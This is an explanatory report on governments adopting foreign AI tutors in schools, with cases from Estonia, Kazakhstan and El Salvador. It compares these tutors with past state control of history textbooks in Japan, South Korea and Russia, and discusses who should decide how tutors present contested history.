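# Foreign AI Tutors and the Teaching of Contested History in National Schools

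## How a foreign AI model becomes a country's school tutor

An AI tutor is a program that answers pupils' questions, explains a topic again if they don't understand it the first time, and sets exercises, all in ordinary written language. Since 2025, several governments have started supplying AI tutors to their schools. Few built the underlying language model themselves, and most adapted one from an American company, often OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Some developers instead use Chinese open-weight models, whose makers publish the trained parameters so that others can run and retrain the models.

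The origin of the model hardly matters for algebra, but it matters more for history and civics, because countries, and groups within them, disagree about wars, borders, occupations and past governments. An account of such an event can be entirely true and still favour one reading through its framing, meaning its choice of facts, words, causes and emphasis. How much a ministry of education can change the framing of a tutor's answers depends on which parts of the tutor it controls.

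### The layers of a tutor

A tutor starts as a general language model. The supplier trains the model to predict each next word fragment in a very large body of text. After each batch of predictions, software compares them with the real text and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the next predictions slightly better. What the model can later write about a country's partition depends first on which accounts that text contains and how common each one is.

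After this stage, a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. The supplier therefore fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers, or pairs of answers that human raters have ranked. Fine-tuning shapes when the model answers, when it refuses and how much it hedges. People decide which answers count as good, and on a disputed event that decision is partly a historical judgement. The finished general model is called the base model of any tutor built on it.

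The supplier also sets rules on what customers may do with the model. OpenAI's rules include limits on what localisation may change. Localisation means adapting a globally supplied model to one country's language, law, curriculum and customs.

The next step is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions in plain language that the tutor's operator places before each of the pupil's questions. It might require the tutor to answer in the national language, ask the pupil a question before explaining anything, or use the curriculum's place names. An official can rewrite the prompt in an afternoon, but this doesn't change the model's parameters, and the model may follow the instructions imperfectly.

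Retrieval gives the model outside text to answer from. The software searches a store of approved material, such as a history textbook, and picks the passages closest to the pupil's question. The model still writes the answer, so its habits of wording remain, but the ministry has chosen the facts it is given. Permission to use the material can be an obstacle. In Estonia, teachers want to know whether they may copy textbook content into AI applications, according to Kuulutaja's *TI-Hüppe esimene õppeaasta* (2026).

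Age filters check questions and answers for material unsuitable for minors. Some of this work is specific to each country. Ivo Visak, who heads the foundation behind Estonia's school tutor, explained in GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* that generic advice to call 911 has to be replaced with the European emergency number, 112, and the names of Estonian youth services. A filter that is strict about violence could also unintentionally remove detail from an answer about a massacre or a deportation in a history lesson.

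The last layer is the teacher, who decides whether a class uses the tutor for a topic, sets the task and corrects what comes back. Control over the layers usually divides like this:

| Layer | Who controls it | What a ministry can do about a history answer |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Supplier | Choose a different model |
| Fine-tuning | Supplier, unless it offers customers this service or publishes the parameters | Ask for changes, or retrain an open-weight model |
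| Supplier's rules | Supplier | Negotiate, or decline the product |
| System prompt | Ministry or its agency, within the supplier's rules | Set the language, the terms and the form of an answer |
| Retrieval | Ministry, which picks the material | Put approved texts in front of the model |
| Age filters | Supplier for the basic filter, ministry for local additions | Adjust what pupils of a given age can discuss |
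| Teacher | School | Train teachers and issue guidance |

Some ministries do not use the layers open to them. A country that distributes the supplier's standard education product unchanged leaves every layer except the teacher to the supplier.

### Estonia

Estonia's national programme is the best documented, and it makes substantial use of the middle layers. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that it would supply ChatGPT Edu, its version of ChatGPT for schools and universities, to Estonian secondary schools, starting with grades 10 and 11 by September. The programme is called AI Leap (TI-Hüpe in Estonian), after Tiger Leap, which put computers into the country's schools in the 1990s. The state pays half of the pilot year's €4 million cost, and private companies pay the other half.

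The Estonian Ministry of Education and Research first planned for 20,000 pupils and 3,000 teachers to start in September 2025, and another 38,000 pupils and 2,000 teachers a year later, according to its *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative*. Teachers started on time, in August 2025, with premium accounts for ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. According to a case study of the programme by Apolitical, a network for public servants, Estonian law gave schools no basis for using AI applications in formal lessons until an amendment in December 2025, so the pupils' app did not open until late January 2026.

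That app runs on ChatGPT, but when a pupil requests an essay on the Greek gods, it asks what the essay is for and whether the pupil is short of time. Ordinary ChatGPT writes the essay. *As Schools Embrace A.I. Tools, Skeptics Raise Concerns* (Singer, 2026) reports that researchers at the University of Tartu worked with OpenAI on this change. AI Leap's technical team keeps refining the system instructions as users respond, and continuously tests the app against 19 criteria that Estonian educational psychologists wrote. Outside language lessons, the app replies only in Estonian. The examples in Apolitical's case study all concern how the app tutors, such as helping a pupil to plan or asking for the reasoning behind an answer, and none concerns how it describes the past. Whether OpenAI also fine-tuned a model for Estonia is not public.

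In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) reported that ChatGPT Edu reached over 20,000 pupils and 4,600 teachers in Estonia. The pupil figure matches enrolment in grades 10 and 11 across the country's 154 upper secondary schools, so it probably counts everyone with access. Apolitical reports that by March 7,700 pupils had activated accounts and just under half of those used the app each week, or fewer than one in five of the 20,000. Teachers adopted their tools faster. By March, 71 per cent had activated an account, and the number active each week had risen from 1,456 to 3,523.

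National averages also hide differences between schools. A contributor to the pupils' side of the programme interviewed 22 pupils and 11 teachers in five schools between February and April. The resulting article, Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026), describes a wide gap between schools and reports that in some, people did not know how to create an account.

Pupils seem to like the app less than they did at first. About 900 pupils tried it in the autumn of 2025, and many liked getting questions instead of answers. *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (Park, 2026), which summarises the programme's first-year report in Korean, gives a later satisfaction score of 3.07 out of 5. It also gives a net promoter score of −27.5, meaning the share of pupils unlikely to recommend the app was 27.5 percentage points higher than the share who were enthusiastic about it. Only 182 pupils answered, so the numbers are rough, but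 they fit what the development head of a Tallinn school told the programme's partners at a meeting in November 2026. Pupils there find that the app asks too many questions, and some switch to another chatbot that gives the answer at once. Visak now expects the app to change, because pupils may lose interest if it only asks questions.

Nobody yet knows whether the app improves learning. The University of Tartu is running a randomised controlled trial with Stanford University and OpenAI, and had planned to report in 2026. On 10 November, OpenAI introduced a report on its education partnerships in *Closing the AI guidance gap in education*. By Park's account, that report contained no measured learning results from Estonia. Jaan Aru, who leads the Tartu study, spoke at the November meeting, but Kuulutaja reported no results from him. The trial tracks test performance, motivation, persistence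 and self-regulation, so as described so far, it will not show what pupils came to think about any historical event.

There is no public list of the subjects the app covers. It is a general tool for upper secondary pupils, and the published descriptions don't exclude history or civics, so pupils can presumably ask it about the Soviet annexation of 1940. Between January and June 2026, a working group at the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics assessed the programme and identified 12 risks. One is that the app may lack grounding in the Estonian curriculum, Estonian-language learning resources and local culture. Another, "value drift", is that an app controlled by an outside supplier may convey values at odds with those of the Estonian state. A third is that a tutor built with Estonia's own skills and infrastructure could be worse and less secure than a foreign cloud service. AI Leap, which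 published the risks, stresses that they are scenarios, and the summary gives no measurements of what the app tells pupils.

Vocational schools joined the programme in the autumn of 2026 (Õpetajate Leht, *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi*, 2026), so the app's answers about the past will reach a larger share of each year group.

### Kazakhstan, Jordan, Singapore and newer partners

In January 2026, OpenAI brought its government partners into a programme called Education for Countries. The first group was Estonia, Greece, the Italian university body CRUI, Slovakia, Trinidad and Tobago, Kazakhstan, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan. The programme covers quite different things, and in several of these countries it does not provide pupils with a tutor.

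In Kazakhstan, the tool is for teachers. In November 2025 a Kazakh financial services company announced an agreement with OpenAI to provide ChatGPT Edu to 165,000 educators. By May 2026, according to OpenAI, over 84,000 educators across all 20 regions had completed training, and 44,000 active users had sent 1.5 million prompts in the first month. Those active users were a little over a quarter of the announced number and averaged about 34 prompts each. OpenAI does not break the use down by subject. If a history teacher uses the tool to prepare a lesson on the Soviet famine of the 1930s, the model's framing reaches pupils only after the teacher has read it and perhaps changed it.

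Jordan, by contrast, has an assistant for pupils as well, called Siraj. The National Council for Future Technology leads the initiative behind it. OpenAI reports that over 1 million pupils and over 100,000 teachers "have engaged" it, which could mean anything from daily homework to a single visit. There is no weekly figure to compare with Estonia's. OpenAI does not state which subjects Siraj covers, or whether they include history or civics.

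Singapore joined in May 2026 on different terms. Its education ministry and GovTech, the government's technology agency, build the tools themselves with OpenAI's support. OpenAI names only one subject, mother-tongue languages, which pupils practise interactively. It does not mention history or civics, and it gives no user numbers for schools. Since the ministry's own teams write the application, they can presumably choose the system prompt and the material the application retrieves from the start.

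Armenia is the newest case. PAN.am's *Armenian public schools gain access to ChatGPT Edu* reported in September 2026 that public schools could use the product from the 2026–27 school year, through an account for each school. The accompanying guidelines address principals, their deputies, heads of subject associations and teachers, which suggests that the product is for staff, at least for now. Subject coverage and usage are not public. Armenia is in dispute with Azerbaijan over recent history and with Turkey over older history, so it would be a natural place to watch for complaints about how the product presents these disputes. OpenAI had promised to name more partner countries before the end of 2026.

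Some governments have given teachers a larger role. Greece set national conditions for AI in secondary schools in May 2026. Under these conditions, which Park relays from OpenAI's report, schools take part voluntarily, trained teachers supervise, and each participating school appoints an AI coordinator. Iceland went further and kept pupils out of its pilot. Several hundred Icelandic teachers have been trying Gemini or Anthropic's Claude for tasks such as lesson planning, and the University of Iceland will study how they use the tools.

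Other announcements so far are mostly promises to reach large numbers of people, and their figures don't show how many have used a tutor. Singer lists Microsoft's plan to bring AI tools and training to more than 200,000 pupils and educators in the United Arab Emirates, its offer of training to 150,000 teachers in Thailand, and OpenAI's pledge to make ChatGPT available to teachers in India's government schools.

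### El Salvador

El Salvador has the boldest announcement and the most striking test result, and press coverage has tended to join the two. They need separating.

In December 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said it would use its chatbot Grok to develop a tutoring system with El Salvador for more than a million pupils in thousands of schools. The country's school reform had begun with ten schools in 2024, according to Estrategia & Negocios' *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (2026), and grew into a pilot in 171 public schools. El Salvador in English's *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education* lists Kira Learning and I Hate Flying Bugs alongside Grok as part of the pilot.

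In June 2026, 1,198 pupils in the pilot schools sat PISA for Schools, a version of the OECD's test of 15-year-olds that compares individual schools with international benchmarks. In September, President Nayib Bukele said their results in reading, mathematics and science were comparable with the 2022 averages of Germany and Sweden (Minero, 2026, *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel*).

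The available evidence is not enough to credit Grok with this. The agreement with xAI came only six months before the test, when the pilot was already under way. There are no public figures for how many of the 1,198 pupils used Grok, or for how long. Over the same period, the schools also received teacher training, new materials, continuous assessment, monitoring and better connectivity. Bukele has said that the AI tutors should not get all the credit.

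The choice of schools is a bigger problem. Two days after the announcement, Bukele explained in Diario La Página's *Presidente Bukele aclara resultados de PISA for Schools* (2026) that the government had not chosen the 171 schools at random. They had the infrastructure, the internet connection and a school community willing to try the new model. He acknowledged a selection effect and said that the results do not represent the national average. The national results came out the next day. El Salvador in English's *El Salvador’s Ministry of Education Presents PISA 2025 Results* (2026) gives a reading score of 366, up two points since 2022, when the average across OECD countries was 476. The pilot schools reportedly scored so far above the national average that it would be surprising if their pupils had started from it. Bukele's figures don't include the same pupils' earlier scores or a comparison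 with similar schools outside the pilot, either of which would show how much the reform added.

The expansion is going ahead regardless. By September the programme had spread to more than 1,000 schools, and Bukele promised to extend it to all public schools within 18 months. Estrategia & Negocios gives the reform's target as about 500,000 pupils, half the number in the xAI announcement. The World Bank supports the effort with a programme for grades 2 to 11, which it describes in terms of foundational skills (World Bank, 2026). Published descriptions of the tutor mention mathematics exercises and reading comprehension, but whether it also covers history or civics is not public. The test added science but no history, so a history teacher could learn very little from the result.

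### A default tutor and a chatbot of the pupil's own choosing

By early 2024, a year and a half before AI Leap began, 90 per cent of Estonian upper secondary pupils had used AI for learning, according to a study cited in Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026). Many of them used ChatGPT, the product on which the state later built its own tutor. The state's tutor may therefore change little, since Estonian pupils could get an American company's account of the Second World War with or without it.

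When a school system supplies a foreign AI model as its standard tutor, the education ministry becomes responsible for the tutor's account of history. The ministry has endorsed the tutor much as it endorses a textbook, so pupils and parents may reasonably take the tutor's answers as the school's. A minority group or neighbouring government that objects to an answer can complain to a minister, who can get the tutor's system prompt changed. The ministry has no say over the system prompt of a chatbot that a pupil chooses to use at home.

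A default tutor also makes the accounts of history that pupils receive more alike. Pupils who choose for themselves use different chatbots, so a slanted answer from one reaches only its users. A default gives a whole year group the same base model under the same instructions, so corrections and mistakes both reach everyone at once. A pupil whose homework requires the tool also cannot easily stop using it. Estonia has reduced this problem by letting teachers and pupils decide how much to use its app, which Visak calls "a pedagogically guided alternative to widely used commercial AI models."

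Pupils are free to stop using the tutor, which is a problem for the ministry. Before the launch, ERR News' *Students may not be interested in using AI developed with state participation* reported that pupils did not want the app, and usage figures since then partly support this. A pupil who finds the tutor tiresome can ask a commercial chatbot the same question about 1940, and Estonia's instructions do not apply there. One idea for bringing pupils back, raised at the November meeting, is to offer more personal AI agents tailored to the pupil and the school subject. A history agent would need its own instructions and source material, and someone in Estonia would have to decide what went into them.

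## How states decide what schools teach about the past

Governments were deciding what pupils should read about the past long before AI tutors existed, and they built their procedures around textbooks. They fight over textbooks because they expect them to shape what pupils believe, and some studies of curriculum reform support this expectation. In the three common arrangements, the state issues one textbook for every school, approves several and lets schools or local authorities choose, or leaves the choice entirely to schools.

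### One book, a list, or free choice

Japan has chosen its textbooks in several ways. Teachers could use whatever books they liked before the government founded a national school system in 1872 and for some years afterwards, according to Beauchamp and Rubinger's *Textbooks*. In 1881 the education ministry began publishing a list of texts it considered appropriate. The government later designated the books itself, until the end of the Second World War. Since 1948 it has screened manuscripts submitted by independent authors. In England, schools still choose their own textbooks, which don't need state approval.

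Where textbook choice is free, the state influences the account of the past only indirectly, through the curriculum and examinations. With a single state textbook, the ministry both commissions and approves the text, so no outside body can reject it. An approved list separates these roles, and Japan's current system separates them to a considerable degree.

*Procedures up to the Use of Textbooks*, from Japan's education ministry (MEXT), describes how the ministry approves textbooks. Private publishers write the books, following the national curriculum guidelines and a set of authorisation standards, and apply for approval. The ministry's textbook specialists and a council that advises the minister examine each manuscript, and the minister decides on the basis of the council's report. Usually several books pass for each subject. Local boards of education choose among them for public elementary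 and junior high schools, while high schools and private schools choose for themselves, according to *Japan's Textbook Screening and History Textbook Controversies*.

Japan's education ministry announces its textbook standards in advance. They aim to make textbooks "objective and impartial", according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Textbook Examination Procedure*. Those words leave examiners a lot of discretion when a textbook covers a contested war. In January 2014, the education ministry reduced that discretion by requiring publishers to give the government's own view sufficient weight, a change that *The Abe Government and the 2014 Screening* criticises as a step backwards.

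A publisher whose manuscript draws objections can revise it. The main alternative has been to go to court, which is slow. Ienaga Saburō, a historian who wrote textbooks, sued over the screening system in 1965. In 1970 a court hearing his second lawsuit found the system unconstitutional, but another court found no censorship in it. Education Week (1985) reported that his appeal was still unresolved twenty years after he first sued. The Supreme Court eventually ruled the system constitutional, as MEXT notes in a white paper. Human-rights law also sets some limits on what a state may teach as fact, but most textbook disputes fall well within those limits.

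### Japan and the protests of 1982

In the summer of 1982, Japanese newspapers reported that the ministry's screening had softened high school textbooks' account of the war in China. That July, the Christian Science Monitor's *History of WWII, revised by Japan, angers neighbors* described the key changes. The textbooks no longer used "military aggression" or "invade", and they called the Japanese army's conquest of Chinese territory in the 1930s an "advance". The dispute was almost entirely about framing, since both "invade" and "advance" can describe an army crossing a border, but only "invade" implies that the army had no right to be there.

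China and South Korea protested that the changes distorted history. According to Memory and Reconciliation, a website on disputes over Asia's wartime past, the press reports were wrong about that year's changes. But Ienaga had already had to resist pressure to use the word "advance" in his own work.

The Japanese government settled the matter anyway in August, when Chief Cabinet Secretary Miyazawa Kiichi issued a statement that led to a new criterion for screening textbooks. The criterion, known as the neighbouring countries clause, requires textbooks to treat modern history involving Japan's Asian neighbours with regard for international understanding and cooperation. Two foreign governments had thus obtained a permanent change in Japan's textbook standards.

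The neighbouring countries clause did not end the dispute. In March 2001 the ministry certified the *New History Textbook*, after revisions. The book was meant to correct what its writers saw as a leftist bias, partly by giving more of the international context of Japan's colonisation of Korea. People protested in Japan, China and both Koreas, and historians issued an international appeal against it. Since 2014, examiners have had to apply the clause alongside the rule on the government's own view, and the two conflict where Japan and a neighbour disagree.

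### South Korea's state textbook

South Korea has alternated between a single state-written history textbook and a list of approved private ones. President Park Chung-hee, a military ruler, imposed the state textbook in 1973, and schools got approved alternatives only in 2003, according to Rufina Park's *South Korea Nationalizes History Textbooks*. In October 2015, the government of his daughter, Park Geun-hye, announced that it would return to a single state textbook in 2017.

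Her government argued that some of the private books were left-leaning and favoured North Korea. A court had already ruled that the ministry had the right to revise approved textbooks, according to The Organization for World Peace's *South Korea Scraps Rewrite of History Books*. The prime minister, Hwang Kyo-ahn, still wanted the books replaced, arguing that children should not learn from biased history textbooks.

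One disputed change in the state books was to describe August 1948 as the establishment of the Republic of Korea, where earlier books had usually referred to the establishment of its *government*. Many Koreans date the republic to the provisional government that independence activists formed in exile in 1919, and they thought the new wording belittled the independence movement. NDTV reported that liberal critics also saw the project as an attempt to glorify the elder Park's dictatorship. The opposition extended well beyond liberals, though. Sino-NK's *History and the State* (2017) describes all of South Korea's major daily newspapers as united against the plan, which is rare in a sharply divided press.

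By 2016 the South Korean government had retreated and said that schools could choose between state and private textbooks. Only one of roughly 5,500 middle and high schools adopted a state textbook, and a parents' lawsuit temporarily stopped that school from using it, according to History News Network's *South Korea’s New Leader Abolishes State-Issued History Textbooks*. Parliament had impeached President Park in December 2016 over a corruption scandal, so it is hard to tell how much schools were rejecting her rather than the books. Her successor, Moon Jae-in, abolished the state textbooks within days of taking office in May 2017, calling them "outdated and one-sided".

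The state wrote, printed and endorsed the books, but they failed because schools could decline them. If Park had kept the original plan, which gave schools no alternative, pupils would have used the books at least until the government changed.

### Russia's textbook of 2023

Russian schools had no such option in 2023. On 7 August, Education Minister Sergei Kravtsov and Vladimir Medinsky, an aide to President Putin, presented new history textbooks for grades 10 and 11. Medinsky co-wrote them with Anatoly Torkunov, the rector of a state university for diplomats, and Alexander Chubaryan of the Russian Academy of Sciences. Meduza's *Such unique times are rare in history* (2023) reported that the final-year textbook had rewritten chapters on the 1970s to the 2000s and a new chapter on events since 2014, with a section on the war in Ukraine.

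Kravtsov defended the change on grounds of consistency. He said teachers had previously made their own lesson plans, which had led to varied interpretations and confusion (The World (2023) quotes him on the ministry's new "uniform program"). A ministry that wanted pupils to have a reliable account could make the same argument, but in this case the change put a single wartime account into every school. According to Kravtsov in SBS's *Russia unveils new history textbooks that praise the invasion of Ukraine*, the book took just under five months to write. He wanted it in all schools by 1 September, which left teachers and historians little more than three weeks to examine it.

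Pupils read in Russia's new history textbook that human civilisation could have ended if Putin had not started his "special military operation", according to BBC's *Russia's new schoolbook aims to justify war on Ukraine*. Meduza's *New Russian history textbook includes chapter on war in Ukraine* (2023) quotes from a version that a teacher in Arkhangelsk photographed in May, before the launch. According to that version, the West was using Ukraine as a "striking fist", and Moscow learned in January 2022 that Ukraine was preparing to seize the Donbas and Crimea by force. The wording of the launched edition may differ.

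Kravtsov's word "reunification" for the annexation of Crimea is framing. The claim that Ukraine was planning an offensive is a factual one, and no evidence supports it. The difference matters for anyone writing approval criteria, because checking for accuracy would not catch "reunification", and a false statement would get past a rule that only requires balance between accounts.

Ukraine objected through its Center for Countering Disinformation, a state body. *Новый учебник истории России (2023) как инструмент государственной пропаганды* (2025), a discourse analysis of the final-year textbook, found that its narratives mirror those of pro-government media. Neither the objection nor the analysis affected Russian schools. Russian law punishes people who "discredit" the armed forces, so a teacher who contradicts the book in class takes a legal risk. Newer editions present the invasion as a "forced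 step" to save the world from NATO, the Ukrainian news agency UNN reports in *Russia saved the world from NATO*. Kravtsov has promised to add to the book after a Russian victory.

### El Salvador and the peace accords

El Salvador's dispute began with public ceremonies, and how far it has reached the classroom is less clear. The country's twelve-year civil war, between an American-backed government and left-wing guerrillas, ended with peace accords on 16 January 1992. A truth commission counted 75,000 dead and held the military responsible for most of them. At the village of El Mozote in 1981, soldiers killed nearly 1,000 unarmed civilians, almost half of them under 12. The military maintains that the dead were guerrillas.

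In December 2020, President Bukele called both the war and the accords a "farce" in front of survivors at El Mozote. He argued that two corrupt sides had made a deal, and that the parties that grew out of them had since used the massacre for political ends. The next month he announced that 16 January would honour the war's dead and disappeared instead of commemorating the accords, as WOLA, a research and advocacy organisation on Latin America, reported. In January 2022 the Legislative Assembly, where his supporters had a supermajority, made the change by resolution (Reader Supported News' *Bukele’s War Against the Past in El Salvador*). Two years later, he ordered the destruction of a peace monument that an earlier government had built for the accords' 25th anniversary, according to El Salvador Perspectives' *32nd Anniversary of 1992 Peace Accords* (2024).

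Many victims' advocates opposed El Salvador's day for victims. Nóchez (2021), in *Letter from Academia Scolds Bukele for Depicting Peace Accords as a ‘Farce’*, reported that 107 Salvadoran and foreign academics asked the government to honour the victims by strengthening the accords' positive legacy. In The Christian Science Monitor's *El Salvador questions role of past atrocities in creating new future*, the human rights expert Celia Medrano said the government was "betting on forgetting history". Dorila Marquez, who survived the El Mozote massacre, had not been invited to any ceremony.

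Schools had never taught the war in much depth, although the official study programmes from 2008, still in force in 2022, did cover it. Fourth-graders reached the accords at the end of a long list of national events, and tenth-graders studied the military regimes and the conflict that led up to the accords. An older ministry textbook, *Estudios Sociales y Cívica*, also has a lesson called "From war to peace". In *Una propuesta de mejora curricular desde la perspectiva del pensamiento histórico*, Montoya and Flores (2022) examined the 2008 programmes and found them so crowded that history became a chronology of facts. Only 16 of the 221 history learning targets they classified concerned interpretation.

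Changes since Bukele took office in 2019 are harder to establish. In *La educación para la paz en El Salvador*, Baños Aguilar (2024) writes that every government since the accords had included a "culture of peace" in its education reforms except the present one, which had dropped the subject. Baños Aguilar also acknowledges that earlier governments largely failed to carry out their plans, and that the 1990s reform covered recent history only briefly.

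In November 2025 El Salvador's education minister announced that all study programmes would be replaced, with six million updated textbooks costing $71.4 million. Weeks before the new school year, teachers, heads and unions still did not know what the books would contain, according to El Salvador Now's *Educators, unions await details on curriculum overhaul* (2025). El Faro exposed an internal ministry style manual that bars words such as "feminism", "gender identity" and "diversity" from school materials. The barred terms repeated in El Salvador Perspectives' *Bukele builds 2 schools per day, but what is taught inside?* (2025) do not include the war or the accords. The government's revision of the accords is therefore well documented for monuments and holidays, but not yet for the new textbooks.

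Individual teachers can still fill some of the gap. Laura Quinteros, who teaches seventh grade at a private school, chose to put an account of the El Mozote massacre on her reading list. Some of her pupils came from military families, and she faced a backlash from parents, similar to the pressure that ministries put on teachers elsewhere.

### A textbook that two countries wrote together

Defrance and Pfeil (2013) point out in *Annäherung, Aussöhnung, Kooperation* that French and German historians and history teachers had contributed to the antagonism between their countries, which had fought three wars in seventy years. After 1945, historians from both countries began to discuss each other's textbooks. The idea of writing a joint textbook came at a Franco-German youth parliament in Berlin in January 2003, where pupils met President Jacques Chirac and Chancellor Gerhard Schröder.

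Five French and five German historians wrote the first volume of the joint textbook *Histoire/Geschichte*, according to EuroClio's *Histoire/Geschichte (2006)* (2018). They worked in pairs under joint French and German editors, and a leading school publisher in each country published the book. The French and German versions have identical contents. The first volume opens with the years after 1945 and the memory of the war, including the Holocaust and France's collaborationist Vichy government, as Tes' *Textbook of two nations* (2006) reported at its launch. Two more volumes, published in 2008 and 2011, extended the coverage back to antiquity.

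Both governments wanted the project and neither denied the main facts, conditions that the Asian disputes lacked. Even so, agreement seems to have come more easily on some kinds of history than on others. Körber (2009), in *The Franco-German history textbook from the perspective of specialist didactics*, found that the book mostly covers political history and offers only a limited range of perspectives. There is much less documentation of how many schools used the book than of how it was written. It reached final-year classes in September 2006 as one choice among many, so its existence is better evidence that historians can agree on a text than that pupils read it.

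### A textbook and a tutor as things to approve

All these disputes were about printed text. When newspapers misreported the changes to Japanese textbooks in 1982, anyone with the old and new editions could check the reports. An AI tutor has no fixed text to check, because it composes each answer when the pupil asks. It normally picks each next word fragment partly at random, so two pupils who type the same question may get different answers. The answer can also vary with the wording of the question, what the pupil wrote earlier in the conversation, the language, and the version of the model running that week.

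| | Textbook | AI tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Fixed until the next edition | New for each question |
| Readers | Every pupil has the same pages | Each pupil has a separate conversation |
| Languages | Editors can agree on one text for all versions | Substance may differ from one language to another |
| Topics | Those the authors included | Nearly anything a pupil asks about |
| Changes | A new edition, visible to everyone | A model update or a new instruction, often invisible to schools |
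| Checking before use | Examiners read every page | Examiners read a sample of answers |
| Checking after a complaint | Anyone can open the book | Only someone with the stored conversation can look |

Much of the Japanese procedure would still work for AI tutors. A ministry can publish its criteria for a tutor's history answers, have an outside council judge tutors against them, and approve several so that schools have a choice. That choice is the safeguard that defeated South Korea's state textbook, and a single default tutor removes it. The council can also read a tutor's fixed texts line by line, including the system prompt and the store of approved material for retrieval.

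The answers may still depart from these texts, but reading the texts is an important check, partly because a system prompt is easy to abuse. An official could paste in a list of barred words like El Salvador's. When a ministry changes a textbook, it has to reprint it, and people still have the old edition as evidence, but a changed prompt leaves no trace outside the ministry and its supplier unless someone publishes each version.

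A council can't read all of an AI tutor's answers before pupils see them, as it can with a textbook. Kazakhstan's teachers alone sent 1.5 million prompts in a month. At a minute per answer, one examiner would need 25,000 hours to read the replies, or more than twelve years of full-time work. A council therefore has to judge from a sample, which can miss unacceptable answers. If one in a hundred answers to a question is unacceptable, the council needs to read about 300 answers to that question for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one bad answer. Pupils will also ask questions that the council never thought of.

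Once Japan's education ministry approves a textbook edition, that edition stays the same. An AI tutor can change after approval, so the approval would have to cover a particular model version, prompt and retrieval store, and lapse when any of these changed. A supplier that updates its model on its own schedule could end the approval in the middle of a school year. A ministry that runs an open-weight model itself avoids this problem, because the model changes only when the ministry replaces it.

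States also control what pupils learn by leaving things out of textbooks, and a tutor weakens that control. A Salvadoran pupil whose textbook gives the war two pages can ask a tutor what happened at El Mozote and get a long answer. To keep the tutor as brief as the book, the ministry would have to instruct it to decline such questions or limit its answers, which would be more conspicuous than keeping a chapter short. Kravtsov would have a different complaint, because a tutor produces the varied interpretations he wanted to get rid of.

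Appeals are the hardest part to apply to AI tutors. Ienaga could contest changes to a manuscript that both he and the ministry had, and the South Korean parents could sue over a particular book in a particular school. A parent who objects to a tutor's answer may have only a screenshot, and the ministry may get a different answer when it repeats the question. The ministry could establish what the tutor said if the operator kept each question and answer with the model version and instructions in force at the time, but storing children's conversations raises privacy problems. Corrections are also less reliable, because a corrected sentence in a textbook stays corrected, while a ministry that adds an instruction to a tutor and tests it again can't be sure that the original sentence won't reappear.

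## Four views on who should decide what the tutor says

Any council that approves AI tutors needs a standard for judging their answers, and people disagree about who should set it. Some would leave the decision to each country, while others want the same facts taught everywhere. Human-rights lawyers argue that pupils have a right to more than one account. A fourth group cares more about how a tutor can help with mathematics and reading. Most of these people were writing about curricula, textbooks or AI in general, so applying their arguments to AI history tutors takes some interpretation.

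### National control

The democratic argument for national control predates AI tutors. The American political theorist Amy Gutmann held that citizens have a right to deliberate together about how to educate future citizens. In a passage reproduced in *A Quick Introduction to “Deliberative Democracy” and Democratic Education*, she wrote that enforcing a moral ideal of education, whether liberal or conservative, "without consent of citizens subverts democracy". In *Democracy & democratic education*, Gutmann (1993) called her own ideal "conscious social reproduction", which roughly means that a society's members decide openly what to pass on to their children.

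This view is hard to apply to a foreign supplier. Voters who dislike the history curriculum can replace the government, and parents can lobby the ministry. Neither group has that influence over a company in San Francisco whose staff decided, during fine-tuning, what counts as a good answer about the country's civil war. Gutmann's argument would apply even if the staff decided carefully and well, because it concerns consent rather than quality.

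Ha Jung-woo, the standing vice chairman of South Korea's presidential council on AI strategy, does doubt the quality of foreign models. He wants South Korea to have sovereign AI, mainly meaning models that Koreans build themselves. According to The Diplomat (2025), he argues that a foreign model, however advanced, cannot internalise a nation's language, culture, laws and social values. That claim is too strong, since a foreign model trained on a lot of Korean text will pick up some of all four, but it could still pick up too little.

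Ha also worries about supply. In August 2026 he warned that American export controls on the most capable models could return at any time, according to The Korea Times' *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (2026). He cited the control the United States had placed on Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June. A school system that depends on such a model could lose its tutor in the middle of a term for reasons unrelated to education.

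An argument over South Korea's AI textbooks suggests what supporters of national control want to protect. The Asia Business Daily's opinion column *Errors Such as Dokdo Labeled as "Territorial Dispute Area"* alleged that some ministry-approved AI textbooks used that label for Dokdo, a group of islets that South Korea holds and Japan claims. In the columnist's view, the label sold the islets out to Japan and broke official guidelines that prohibit content denying the country's territory, though to an outsider it is close to a plain description. The column also objected to the term "communist riot" for the Jeju uprising of 1948, which the authorities put down with mass killings.

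The education ministry replied in The Asia Business Daily that the certified AI textbooks pupils use had given no wrong answers on these subjects. The two accounts may not conflict, because the columnist had mentioned and dismissed the excuse that the answers appeared only on teachers' screens. Neither side suggested that anyone outside South Korea should decide what a Korean textbook calls Dokdo.

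Other supporters of national control care more about the infrastructure than about any particular answer. At a UNESCO meeting in September 2026, education ministers called for AI systems that outsiders can audit and for data that schools can take with them when they change supplier. Smith (2026), in *Universities Need AI Infrastructure. They Don’t Need AI Lock-In*, sums this up as "institutions need to be able to leave". He suggests a university should govern its own layer of rules, identities and data, and run whichever models it likes underneath. A ministry could do the same with a tutor's system prompt and store of approved texts. If it disliked one supplier's account of 1940, it could try another without starting again.

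International bodies have encouraged governments to take on this role. In March 2026 UNESCO, UNICEF and the International Telecommunication Union launched a charter to help governments design, build and govern public digital learning platforms (UNICEF, 2026). Díez-Gutiérrez (2026) goes further and describes schools' dependence on large technology companies as a form of "technological colonialism". His remedy, which he calls Educational Digital Sovereignty, requires more than a ministry taking over OpenAI's role. It includes public infrastructure and open-source software, but also community participation and "epistemic decolonization", which roughly means that schools should give weight to knowledge that colonial powers pushed aside.

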